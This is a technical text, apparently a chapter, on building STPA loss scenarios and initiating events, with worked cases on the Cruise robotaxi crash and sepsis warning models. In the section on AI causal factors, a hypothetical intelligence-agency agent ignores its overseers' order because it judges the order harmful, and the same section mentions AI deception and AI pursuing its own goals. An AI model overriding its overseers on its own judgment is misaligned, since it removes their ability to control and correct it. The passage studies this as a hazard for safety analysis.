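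Analysts also ask how a safe action could fail to take effect. The software may command the brakes in time, but the command may not reach them, the brakes may be worn, or the car may slide on ice. A better pedestrian detector would not prevent accidents with these causes.

### From guide words to four classes of scenario

The older way to search for scenarios uses a diagram of the control loop, with guide words such as "feedback delays", "changes over time" or "conflicting control actions" at each point where something can go wrong. The analyst goes round the loop and asks whether each guide word could explain the UCA. The diagram is a useful reminder, but it includes no rules for wording a scenario or deciding when the search is finished. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that this step "feels ad-hoc" compared with step 3, where every entry has a fixed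 form.

Thomas's formal method gives scenarios a fixed form too. It divides them into four classes according to where in the loop things go from right to wrong. For the UCA "The software commands engine shutdown while the lander is in the air", they are:

| Class | What is still right | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air | The software commands shutdown anyway |
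| 2. Feedback | The lander really is in the air | The touchdown input does not show this |
| 3. Control path | The software does not command shutdown | The engines receive a shutdown command anyway |
| 4. Controlled process | The engines receive no shutdown command | They shut down anyway |

Classes 1 and 2 explain why the controller acts unsafely, and classes 3 and 4 cover safe actions that fail. The wording changes with the type of UCA. For example, if the UCA is not braking, the class 3 scenario is that the software commands the brakes and they don't receive the command. With four types of UCA and four classes, sixteen templates cover every case. A team with 12 UCAs starts with 12 × 4 = 48 broad scenarios, and a reviewer can quickly see whether one is missing.

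The team then looks for solutions before adding detail. For class 1, the lander's designers could have made the software block a shutdown unless a landing signal was active. For class 2, they could have added a second source of information, such as the radar altimeter. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) has analysts refine a scenario further only if they have not found a solution at the broad level.

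One way to refine a scenario is to ask people who know the system what could cause it, both with and without a failure. On one real project, this took the experts less than 15 minutes. A more thorough way is to use a general model of the controller to check its responsibilities, how it makes decisions, its process model, how it updates that model, its current mode and its other inputs. This could reveal, for example, that the lander's software was designed to ignore the touchdown sensors for the rest of the descent once it had flagged a fault.

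Class 2 best shows how the method leads to initiating events. Suppose the touchdown sensor works as specified but signals a landing while the lander is still in the air. A working sensor gives that signal when vibration exceeds a certain level, so vibration must have exceeded that level during the descent. The analyst can ask the engineers what might shake the legs before landing. Thomas lists the legs unfolding and the forces from the parachute opening. The analyst can find these events without having thought of either beforehand.

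This reasoning works because the analyst can use the sensor's specification to work back from output to input. With a learned detector, the team has to run tests to search for the images that make it report an empty road, as in the drone experiments with wind and trees.

### What the trials of the method showed

Thomas lists 14 applications of STPA between 2016 and 2024, in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars and software, and reports that every one found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. These scenarios include flaws in an aircraft control system that had already passed certification, and flaws in online software that would have caused large outages about a week later.

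These discoveries are valuable, but they don't show how much the four classes contributed. Thomas, who developed the method, gives no counts of scenarios found with and without it. A second careful look at a system often reveals something new, whatever the method. A fair comparison would give two similar teams the same UCAs and the same amount of time, with one team using the guide-word diagram and the other using the classes.

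Thomas acknowledges that the method has more rules, takes longer to teach, and may or may not take longer to carry out. He also writes that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof could show that every scenario belongs to one of the classes, but not that the team has thought of every cause within a class. For example, an analyst filling in class 2 for the lander could mention only the parachute and miss the legs.

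### Causal factors that AI adds

The guide words were written for any control loop, so they give little help with problems specific to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific list. Its example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. Human overseers check samples of the agent's work and can change its instructions, update it or take it out of service.

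| Part of the loop | Characteristics of AI that matter | Possible scenario at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| How the overseers decide | People depend on the AI; it works faster and knows more than they do; regulation lags behind | The overseers know the agent makes mistakes but keep using it because they cannot manage without it |
| The overseers' process model | Wrong beliefs about the AI's goals or abilities; changes through learning or updates; changed conditions; deception | Suspects adopt new code words, and the overseers assume that the old test results still hold |
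| The process that contains the AI | The AI pursues goals of its own, or ranks the intended goals differently | An agent trained to value privacy does not flag a threat because the flag would identify somebody |
| Commands and feedback | Nobody can fully inspect the AI; commands and reports pass through networks and organisations | Approval of new search terms takes so long that the suspects have changed their language again |

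The list also includes cases in which the AI is right and the overseers are wrong. Suppose they order the agent to flag every message containing a certain common word. The agent ignores the order because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff who review them. The overseers see this only as disobedience and force the change through, which makes the staff more likely to miss a real threat among the false alarms.

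Barrett and colleagues cover only systems in operation in which a human controls a process that contains AI. This excludes training, AI that advises a human controller, and AI that acts as the controller, such as a learned model that brakes a car. The researchers found their list straightforward to apply to the agency example, but they had written both the list and the example. Some entries also can't start an accident by themselves. "AI development outpaces regulation" describes an ongoing condition, so an analyst still has to find out what event would trigger the loss.

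Five factors are worth checking for in almost any system with a learned component.

The inputs may differ from the training data. If the test car's detector was trained on ordinary street footage, it might not recognize people in a carnival parade whose costumes hide their outlines. The initiating event is then the parade, and the city publishes its date in advance.

Updates and retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In the agency example, adding one keyword to the agent's instructions might cause it to flag far too much or become less accurate overall. The update is then the initiating event, even if it improved the result on every case the developers tested.

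People may use a model for something other than its original purpose. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes a system at the Aerospace Corporation, which works on US space programmes. The company took an open-source model that judges whether a text is positive or negative in tone and adapted it to find risks in managers' weekly reports. Negative tone often accompanies risk, but a manager can describe a serious problem in a positive tone.

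Over-trust weakens the checks that would reveal an error. Suppose the agent is wrong about 2% of conversations and the overseers check 50 a week. The chance that they see at least one error in a given week is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the overseers check only five because the past few months have been quiet, the chance drops to 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10. They will probably take much longer to notice the next problem, even though the agent hasn't changed.

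Finally, a model's output can alter its later input. If the agency's flags lead to arrests, other suspects may work out which phrases led to them and stop using those phrases. The agent's training data therefore goes out of date sooner when the agent works well. The managers at the Aerospace Corporation could similarly learn which wording prompts extra questions from head office.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

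These factors mix occurrences, such as an update, with lasting weaknesses, such as a model that assesses tone instead of risk. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, separates the two. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software malfunctions.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a causal chain in which a *triggering condition* in the driving scenario activates a *functional insufficiency* (a weakness in the system), and this leads to *hazardous behaviour* by the vehicle. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the surrounding traffic. In the paper's example, a car with automatic distance control comes up behind a slower vehicle on a bend (the triggering condition). The radar's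 field of view is too narrow for the bend (the functional insufficiency), so the system detects the vehicle late and the car brakes too late (the hazardous behaviour).

The standard divides insufficiencies into two kinds. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit in what the technology can do, such as a radar's field of view being too narrow for the situation. A *specification insufficiency* is a gap in what the engineers asked for. For example, a motorway pilot may be unable to handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the specification. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in learned components, because the training data partly serves as the specification.

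Conrad and Schildbach also analysed a motion planner that looks six seconds ahead. One of their triggering conditions is the end of a traffic jam just beyond that horizon, when the car cannot change lanes. They note that above a certain speed the car may not be able to stop, and a rough estimate shows how strongly that speed depends on context. At speed v, the car covers a distance of 6v in six seconds. With braking deceleration a, it needs v² ÷ 2a to stop, so it will hit the jam if

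v² ÷ 2a > 6v, which means v > 12a

On a dry road, where the car can brake at 10 m/s², the limit is 120 m/s (432 km/h), far above motorway speeds. The planner's specification also allows very slippery roads with a friction coefficient of 0.15, where the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s² and the limit falls to roughly 64 km/h. Road friction can therefore determine whether the same traffic jam is harmless or an initiating event.

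*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the standard as sorting scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The standard is meant to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Step 4 identifies some of the unknown ones so that engineers can test them.

### Writing an initiating event

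A triggering condition is close to an initiating event, but it can be a lasting state, such as low sun, while an initiating event has to happen at some point in time. The analyst also needs to record which person or device should have stepped in. A statement with four parts covers both points:

| Part | Test | Radar example |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | It happens at a particular time and requires the system to respond | The car catches up with a slower vehicle |
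| Context | Without it, the occurrence would do no harm | Both are on a bend |
| Weakness | If somebody removed it, the system would cope | The radar's view is too narrow to detect the vehicle in time |
| Control that should have caught it | It names a controller, an action and the feedback needed | The driver brakes on seeing that the car is not slowing down |

To write such a statement, the analyst can work through a loss scenario in this order:

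1. Mark each part of the scenario as something that happens or something that is already the case.
2. Among the things that happen, choose the first one that requires a response from the system. Anything the system then does wrong is a failed response, like the operator in Loviisa who connects the pump to an empty tank.
3. Describe the true context, as in a UCA, and then imagine the same occurrence without it. If the loss would still follow, the context is wrong or incomplete.
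4. Name the weakness in terms that somebody could test or change. "The AI made a mistake" fails this test.
5. Name the control that should still have prevented the loss, and what it would have needed to know. If there is none, write "none", which is a finding in itself.

Keeping the occurrence and the context apart also makes it possible to estimate later how often they coincide.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

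On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi struck her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that it dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian and the other car before they collided. After the taxi hit the pedestrian, its software classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi moved towards the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors behind this decision: the software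 was wrong about where the pedestrian was, which part of the taxi had hit her, and where the taxi itself was.

Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. Leaving the traffic lane may well be sensible after an ordinary side collision, but the same manoeuvre is a UCA in another context: "The driving software commands a pullover while a person is under the car."

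A repair would have to cover scenarios in all four classes. Exponent's findings mostly fit class 2, in which the information available to the software does not show that a person is under the car. If the control diagram places the collision classifier inside the controller, the same error belongs to class 1. In another class 1 scenario, the software has the right information but prioritizes clearing the lane. In class 3, the software keeps the car still, but a remote operator's command moves it. In class 4, nobody commands any movement, and the car rolls down a hill. None of these other scenarios happened, but a better detector would not prevent any of them.

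There are two initiating events to write, because the collision and the dragging are separate sources of injury. For the collision, the occurrence is that another vehicle throws a pedestrian into the taxi's path, and the context is that the taxi is too close to stop. An analyst could still ask whether the taxi should slow down when it is tracking a person and a car that are about to collide. For the dragging, the statement might be:

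| Part | Dragging of the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Occurrence | The taxi comes to a stop after a collision |
| Context | A pedestrian is underneath it |
| Weakness | The software can lose track of a person close to the car, misclassify the collision and start a pullover without confirming that nobody is underneath |
| Control that should have caught it | Remote assistance staff check the surroundings before the taxi moves, but the taxi does not wait for them |

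The last row is based on *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, which describes the pullover as starting almost instantly, before the remote team could assess the situation. The remote team seems to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis response team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Feedback therefore reached the remote team too late for them to act, and did not reach the people who had to explain the crash.

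Information about the crash did not properly reach the regulator either. Cruise reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. One stated reason was that Cruise had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the taxi had moved forward and dragged the pedestrian. In STPA terms, the regulator is a controller whose control action is to suspend a permit, and it needed this information to decide whether to do so. An analysis limited to the taxi would leave out this second control loop, between the regulator and Cruise.

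The published evidence has limits. According to a Cruise filing in a California regulatory proceeding, a judge ordered the company to submit the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which includes Exponent's findings. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The technical findings are embarrassing for Cruise, which makes them more credible. But *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* points out that Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both state that safety engineering and operational safety practices were outside their scope. Their reports therefore explain why the software made the car pull over, but not why its designers let it move before anybody had checked. An STPA would go on to examine that design decision.

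### From 103 scenarios to 55

A single hazard can produce many scenarios. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2023), Graubohm, Loba and colleagues tested whether STPA can identify the triggering conditions that ISO 21448 calls for. The team, based at the Technical University of Braunschweig and supported by Volkswagen, analysed one hazard, a driverless car coming too close to a pedestrian.

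The researchers first described two kinds of hazardous behaviour, failing to stop for a pedestrian in the lane and steering out of the lane towards one. From these they derived 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involved errors by a remote human driver, because these needed a separate analysis. The other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios, partly because the researchers distinguished between a pedestrian who had been in the lane for some time and one who had just entered it.

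The researchers then kept only the 55 scenarios that a triggering condition could explain. The other 48 mainly involved faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. For the remaining scenarios, they looked for causes in the car's surroundings and chose 18 triggering conditions, such as rain, a dirty road and low sun. They recorded the insufficiency that connects each condition to each scenario. For example, low sun can explain late braking because it dazzles a sensor that is not robust enough against glare.

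This link was necessary because some conditions fitted more than 40 of the 55 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions. "Rain" alone could explain almost any scenario, so it doesn't help an engineer much until someone states which component the rain affects and how.

The sorting makes sense for a team that has to satisfy two standards, but it could separate causes that should be analyzed together. A short delay in the car's network might be harmless unless low sun has already delayed detection. Under this procedure, one team would study the delay and another the sun. Graubohm and colleagues suggest looking for ways to connect the discarded scenarios to the malfunction analysis, which would help if somebody also checked combinations of causes.

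They also warn that if the team overlooks a type of hazardous behaviour, the analysis will miss every scenario that depends on it. They disagree with critics who call the search for causes random brainstorming, because each step starts from a specific UCA. But they leave open how to check that an analysis was thorough, and whether it would remain manageable for a whole vehicle, given that one hazard produced 103 scenarios.

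### A count that does not add up

The analysis of the Aerospace Corporation's language system is larger. One model flags paragraphs with a negative tone as risks. A second model compares these paragraphs across customers and sends a person any that are at least 65% similar, because a problem shared by several customers may threaten the whole space sector. Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures, including ones for the tuning of the models and the instructions to managers. They report 69 loss scenarios from UCAs, 86 other loss scenarios, and more than 100 proposed remedies.

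The 86 other scenarios add up:

23 (action not executed) + 33 (action badly executed) + 30 (controlled process) = 86

The 69 do not:

39 (algorithm, other controllers' input, controller failure) + 19 (process model) + 25 (feedback) = 83

Crombie and Byrne don't explain the difference of 14, so the total could be 155 or 169. Fourteen scenarios may appear under two headings, which would be natural because bad feedback often causes a wrong process model, or one of the figures may be wrong.

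The analysts wrote three scenarios for each of the 13 control structures, one under each heading, for a total of 39. Using the same headings every time helps avoid gaps, but it means that the number of scenarios mostly reflects the number of diagrams. Many of the remedies are general, such as peer reviews, staffing and better requirements. The more specific ones include choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's input.

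Such an analysis would be easier to act on if it named the occurrence, its context, the weakness and the control. Suppose a launch site is running short of helium, and one manager finds a second supplier just in time. The manager's report that week is the occurrence, and its cheerful tone is the context. The weakness is that the first model selects paragraphs by tone, so the shortage never reaches the comparison with other customers. The company misses the risk even though the manager reported honestly and the model judged the tone correctly. The control would be to have a person regularly read a sample of the positive paragraphs.

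### When to stop

Every cause has earlier causes, so analysts need rules for when to stop searching. The most useful rule, which follows from Thomas's method, is that they can stop refining a scenario once they have a solution that works for all its more detailed versions. For example, if the taxi is not allowed to move after any collision until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath, the team does not need to list every way the software could misclassify an impact. It still needs to examine the new control, because that person can also be wrong.

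The limits of each class also keep the team from writing the same chain of causes several times. For class 1, Thomas stops at the controller's boundary, once the analyst knows which inputs would lead to the unsafe action. Class 2 covers why those inputs were wrong. If an input is itself an unsafe action by another controller, the analyst records it as a UCA and examines it there.

Outside the system boundary, the search can end at the first event that nobody in the system controls. Cruise could not stop another driver from hitting a pedestrian, so investigating why that driver did so would have added little. The analysis should continue into the causes of the taxi's response, which was within Cruise's control.

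The team can stop adding triggering conditions when new ones expose only weaknesses already on the list and require the same controls. Graubohm and colleagues used a single entry for rain, which was enough to test their method, although ISO 21448 suggests finer distinctions. A team designing a sensor may need to separate rain from hail, since a remedy for one might not work for the other.

The team can stop tracing an unsafe action back once it has found a condition that somebody can test for, detect or avoid, and a control that works when the model is wrong. Stopping at "the model misclassified the image" is too early because nobody can act on that, but the team does not have to discover what happened inside the model. For example, if tests show that the detector misses people in carnival costumes, the operations manager can keep the cars away from the parade without knowing which part of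 the costume caused the misses.

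## A worked analysis of a sepsis warning system

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can be fatal. In infants born very early, the late-onset form appears after the first week of life and comes from bacteria in their surroundings. Doctors find it hard to recognize because its early signs resemble those of other conditions. A blood culture, the laboratory test that confirms it, often turns positive only once the illness is well advanced. Many doctors therefore start antibiotics before sepsis is confirmed, and the drugs can harm infants who do not need them. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a program that could warn doctors sooner, and Rismani and colleagues used it as the first case for PHASE, their adaptation of STPA to AI.

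### What the two studies report

*Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (van den Berg, Medina and colleagues, 2023) describes the program. Its developers used the records of infants born at 32 weeks of pregnancy or earlier and admitted between 2008 and 2019, and matched 292 who had late-onset sepsis with 1,497 who did not. The inputs are minute-by-minute heart rate and oxygen saturation. The developers took care to leave out anything that would reveal that a doctor already suspected sepsis. They tried three techniques, including logistic regression, which weights the inputs and turns the total into a probability.

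At the moment when doctors first suspected sepsis, the logistic regression model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.73. This means the model has a 73% chance of scoring a randomly chosen infant with sepsis higher than one without, compared with 50% for guessing. When the developers simulated hourly predictions over each infant's whole stay, the model detected at least 47% of cases before doctors suspected them, without exceeding three alarms a day. The developers treated three alarms a day as the threshold for alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding.

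Both results come from stored records. When Rismani and colleagues did their analysis, the program was running in "shadow mode", making predictions that clinicians did not use. Their STPA of its clinical use therefore concerns a simulated ward. The analysis includes three hazards, two versions of the control structure and 12 unsafe control actions (UCAs).

The entries below borrow from that analysis, but their wards, numbers and initiating events are illustrative and do not come from either study.

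### From losses to loss scenarios

Three losses are enough for a small analysis:

- L-1: An infant dies or suffers lasting injury.
- L-2: An infant suffers pain or side effects from tests or treatment they did not need.
- L-3: Staff lose time that other infants need.

Two hazards lead to them:

- H-1: The ward leaves an infant with sepsis untreated for more than TBD hours [L-1].
- H-2: The ward tests or treats an infant for sepsis without clinical grounds [L-2, L-3].

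Rismani and colleagues' hazards all name the physician, who misunderstands the program's output, prescribes antibiotics after a wrong diagnosis, or diagnoses sepsis too late. H-1 names the ward instead, so it also covers delays by a nurse, the laboratory or the pharmacy. H-2 includes the words "without clinical grounds" because a sensible test can come back negative, and testing only infants who were certain to be ill would be dangerous.

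Hospital management, at the top of the control structure, decides which wards use the program and what staff must do after an alert. The model team sets the alert threshold. The program reads heart rate and oxygen saturation from the records system and sends alerts to a nurse, who checks the infant and calls the physician. The physician orders blood cultures and starts or stops antibiotics, using the laboratory's results, the nurse's observations and their own examination. The structure also needs two feedback paths that are easy to forget, one to the model team on how each alert turned out and one to management on why staff overrule alerts.

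Rismani and colleagues drew separate diagrams for optional and compulsory alerts, and left nurses and parents out of both for simplicity. A fuller analysis needs to include nurses, because if a nurse does not pass on an alert, the effect is the same as if the program had never sent it.

Four UCAs, each with one scenario, cover the main ways in which this structure can fail:

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
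|---|---|
| UCA-1: The program does not send an alert while an infant is developing sepsis [H-1] | The latest readings have not arrived, so the program scores readings from before the infant fell ill |
| UCA-2: The program sends an alert about a healthy infant while most recent alerts have also been false [H-1, H-2] | The model team chose the threshold for a ward with much more sepsis |
| UCA-3: The physician does not order a blood culture while an infant has sepsis [H-1] | The program sends a correct alert, but the physician dismisses it because earlier ones were false |
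| UCA-4: The physician starts antibiotics while the infant is well [H-2] | A hospital rule requires treatment after every alert |

UCA-2 is unusual because its context has to include the alerts staff have recently received. Rismani and colleagues list "too many alerts" as an unsafe action, but the program sends alerts one at a time, and a single false alert does little damage unless staff have already received many. The link to H-1 is also indirect, since a false alert about one infant can delay treatment for another.

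The scenario for UCA-3 is one of several. The physician might never hear of the alert, the order might not reach the laboratory, or the blood sample might be too small to show the bacteria. Better alerts would not fix the last two problems.

### The same model on two wards

The scenarios for UCA-2 and UCA-3 depend on how common sepsis is. Suppose that the program has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it sends an alert for 80% of infants with sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those without. One assessment is one infant on one day. These numbers are illustrative, as are the two wards:

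| Per 1,000 assessments | Ward A: 10% septic | Ward B: 1% septic |
|---|---|---|
| Infants with sepsis | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 80 | 8 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 80 ÷ 170 ≈ 47% | 8 ÷ 107 ≈ 7.5% |

The last row is the positive predictive value (PPV). As a formula, with p for the share of assessments in which the infant has sepsis,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

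Ward B gets fewer alerts in total, but each one is much less likely to be true. Almost all its infants are healthy, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than there are cases of sepsis. For 47% of alerts to be true, as in ward A, the program would have to cut its false alerts from 99 to nine at the same sensitivity, which requires a specificity of about 99.1%.

The assumed accuracy is optimistic. *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* (Kumar, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports 71% sensitivity and 81% specificity for a score based on similar measurements, among infants whom staff were already evaluating for sepsis. At those rates, about 29% of alerts on ward A and 3.6% on ward B would be true.

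A nurse on the ward sees individual alerts rather than the percentage that are false. If the alerts are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all false is 0.529¹⁰ ≈ 0.002 on ward A and 0.925¹⁰ ≈ 0.46 on ward B. Long runs of false alerts are therefore common on ward B, and staff there correctly learn that an alert is usually false. The physician who dismisses the one true alert has an accurate process model of the alerts but an inaccurate one of the infant's condition. Training that physician to trust the program would make their model of the alerts less accurate.

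Suppose staff on ward B come to act promptly on only half the alerts, true and false alike. The ward then catches 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of its sepsis cases through the program, although nobody has changed the model, its sensitivity is still 80%, and no component has broken.

An alert with low PPV can still be useful. Twelve false alerts for each true case may be acceptable if a nurse needs only two minutes to check the infant, but much less so if every alert leads to a blood sample from a very small baby and a course of antibiotics. Whether an alert alone counts as "clinical grounds" under H-2 therefore depends on the ward and on what staff do next.

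### Three initiating events

Here are the three events, written as initiating-event statements:

| Part | A new ward | Late readings | A compulsory response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The hospital starts using the program on ward B | An update to the records system sends monitor readings in batches every four hours, not every minute | Management orders staff to take blood and start antibiotics after every alert |
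| Context | Sepsis is ten times rarer there than on ward A | An infant falls ill between two batches | The infant is well, and somebody at the bedside can explain the change in the readings |
| Weakness | The program keeps ward A's alert threshold | The program scores the latest readings it has, whatever their age | The program has no information except heart rate and oxygen saturation |
| Control that should have caught it | Management pauses the program or has the threshold changed, for which it needs the share of alerts that prove true | The program tells the nurse that its score is out of date, for which it needs the time of the last reading | The physician examines the infant and withholds treatment, but the order does not allow this |

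In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of one infant's illness, the initiating event is the infection, and the warning system is a response that fails, like the backup cooling at Loviisa. The events in the table belong to a model of the ward, which copes with infections all the time until something changes its ability to do so. An analyst can combine the two models by keeping infection as the initiating event and letting the events in the table change the probability that the response fails.

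**The new ward.** The physicians and infection-control staff on ward B would have known how rarely their infants get sepsis. They may not have known that this mattered, so the analyst has to ask them for the rate. An accuracy test on ward A's data would have shown no problem. A new test on ward B could also have missed the problem if it reported only sensitivity, specificity and AUC, because none of these has to change when sepsis becomes rarer. The developers' matched data could not have supplied the sepsis rate either, because the share of infants with sepsis in that data, about 16%, depends on how many controls the developers matched to each case.

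The same thing can happen without a move. According to *Vital signs, demographics, and clinical events for low-birth-weight infants* (2026), sepsis in neonatal intensive care has declined with more breast milk feeding, better hand hygiene and better care of the tubes that staff place in infants' veins. A successful hygiene campaign could slowly lower the sepsis rate on ward A until the ward resembles ward B. An analyst looking for things that go wrong would be unlikely to list an improvement in hand hygiene.

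The people who run the records system would have known about the update, and a night nurse might have noticed that the readings on the program's screen lagged behind the bedside monitor. A test of the model on stored records would probably have missed the delay, because by the time anyone extracts the data, the late readings have arrived, each marked with the time it was measured. The test therefore gives the model information it did not have when the infant was ill. To find the fault, someone has to record what the program had received at the time of each prediction.

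This program uses no laboratory results, so a laboratory delay would not make its inputs stale. If the developers added a blood count to improve its accuracy, the analysis would need to include the laboratory's timetable.

The order that made responding to warnings compulsory turned the model from an adviser into a controller. An accuracy test would have missed this change because the model's predictions stayed the same. On ward B, full compliance would mean treating 99 infants without sepsis for every eight with it. Nurses would have been the first to know that an infant's heart rate had changed because somebody had just handled the infant, or that staff were taking blood against their own judgement. Parents might have noticed the repeated blood samples.

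A test after the order could even show an improvement. Many studies count a patient as having a suspected infection if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If every alert leads to both, more patients with alerts will meet that part of the sepsis definition. Van den Berg and colleagues' definition is less affected by this problem because it requires a positive culture, though taking more cultures also produces more contaminated samples.

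Management may also issue such an order without intending to. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a nurse at UC Davis, a university hospital in California, who disagreed with a sepsis alert but took blood anyway. The test was negative. She said that overriding the alert required a physician's approval and that she could face disciplinary action if she was wrong. The hospital replied that its protocols are recommendations and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care. Both accounts may be sincere. The analysis depends on whether nurses believe they can refuse, which analysts cannot learn from the protocol alone.

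Rismani and colleagues' analysis of clinical use includes late alerts, alarm fatigue and the compulsory version of the control structure, so it has the elements of all three events, but it does not identify what would trigger them. The researchers consulted developers, but the people most likely to know about these triggers were nurses, parents, records staff and the staff of a second ward.

### Epic's sepsis model in use

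The Dutch program has no published record on a working ward, but Epic Systems' first sepsis model has a long one. Epic, an American company that sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Like the Dutch program, it was a logistic regression model, but it was for adults.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It sent alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients but still missed 67% of those with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could help most.

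About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, a PPV similar to ward B's but with a different cause. A model with the illustrative sensitivity and specificity used above would have a PPV of about 38% where 7% of patients have sepsis. Epic's model did worse mainly because it was poor at telling patients with sepsis from the rest, and testing the model alone was enough to show this.

Epic's own test had not shown it because of how the company defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of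 an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as a predictor.

Rismani and colleagues list this kind of error among their hazards for the Dutch program's data. They describe it as a training set with features that exist only because a physician already suspects sepsis. An STPA that included Epic's data preparation would have had a good chance of finding it. But the Rismani analysis came after the Michigan study, and van den Berg and colleagues had already avoided the error without STPA, so this doesn't prove that the method would have found it first.

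Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, blames the Michigan result on hospital records that were incomplete, late or in fields the model could not read, which would make it a case of stale inputs. The Michigan researchers' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the gap between their figures and Epic's. Singh said Epic's analysis used a different definition and was not wrong.

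In response to the study, Epic said a higher alert threshold would suit physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but also misses more sepsis, and the model was already missing two-thirds of cases.

#### A change of context in 2020

The arrival of COVID-19 resembles the constructed events more closely, because the model stayed the same while its surroundings changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

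The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported receiving too many. In STPA terms, the nurses supplied feedback and someone had the authority to act on it. The study did not measure the accuracy of the extra alerts. They may have been accurate, since the remaining patients were sicker, but according to the study, even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that lacks the staff to respond. Many hospitals had also designed their response around bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with a virus.

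#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different technique, a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version was better than the old one at every site:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four sites | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
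| PPV, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

These figures count each patient once. The alert burden looks heavier when researchers count every score above the threshold as a separate alert, which is how a nurse might experience it. By that measure, a hospital has to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

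The example of the two wards held sensitivity and specificity constant, but the results show that specificity can differ between hospitals. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the least sepsis of the four systems, in 1.8% of the encounters analysed, yet its PPV was 20%, compared with 13% at Michigan, where the rate was 4.1%. MetroHealth's PPV was higher because its specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 6%, so the base rate still matters as the formula predicts. But patients with sepsis may also be easier to distinguish from other patients at a hospital with little sepsis.

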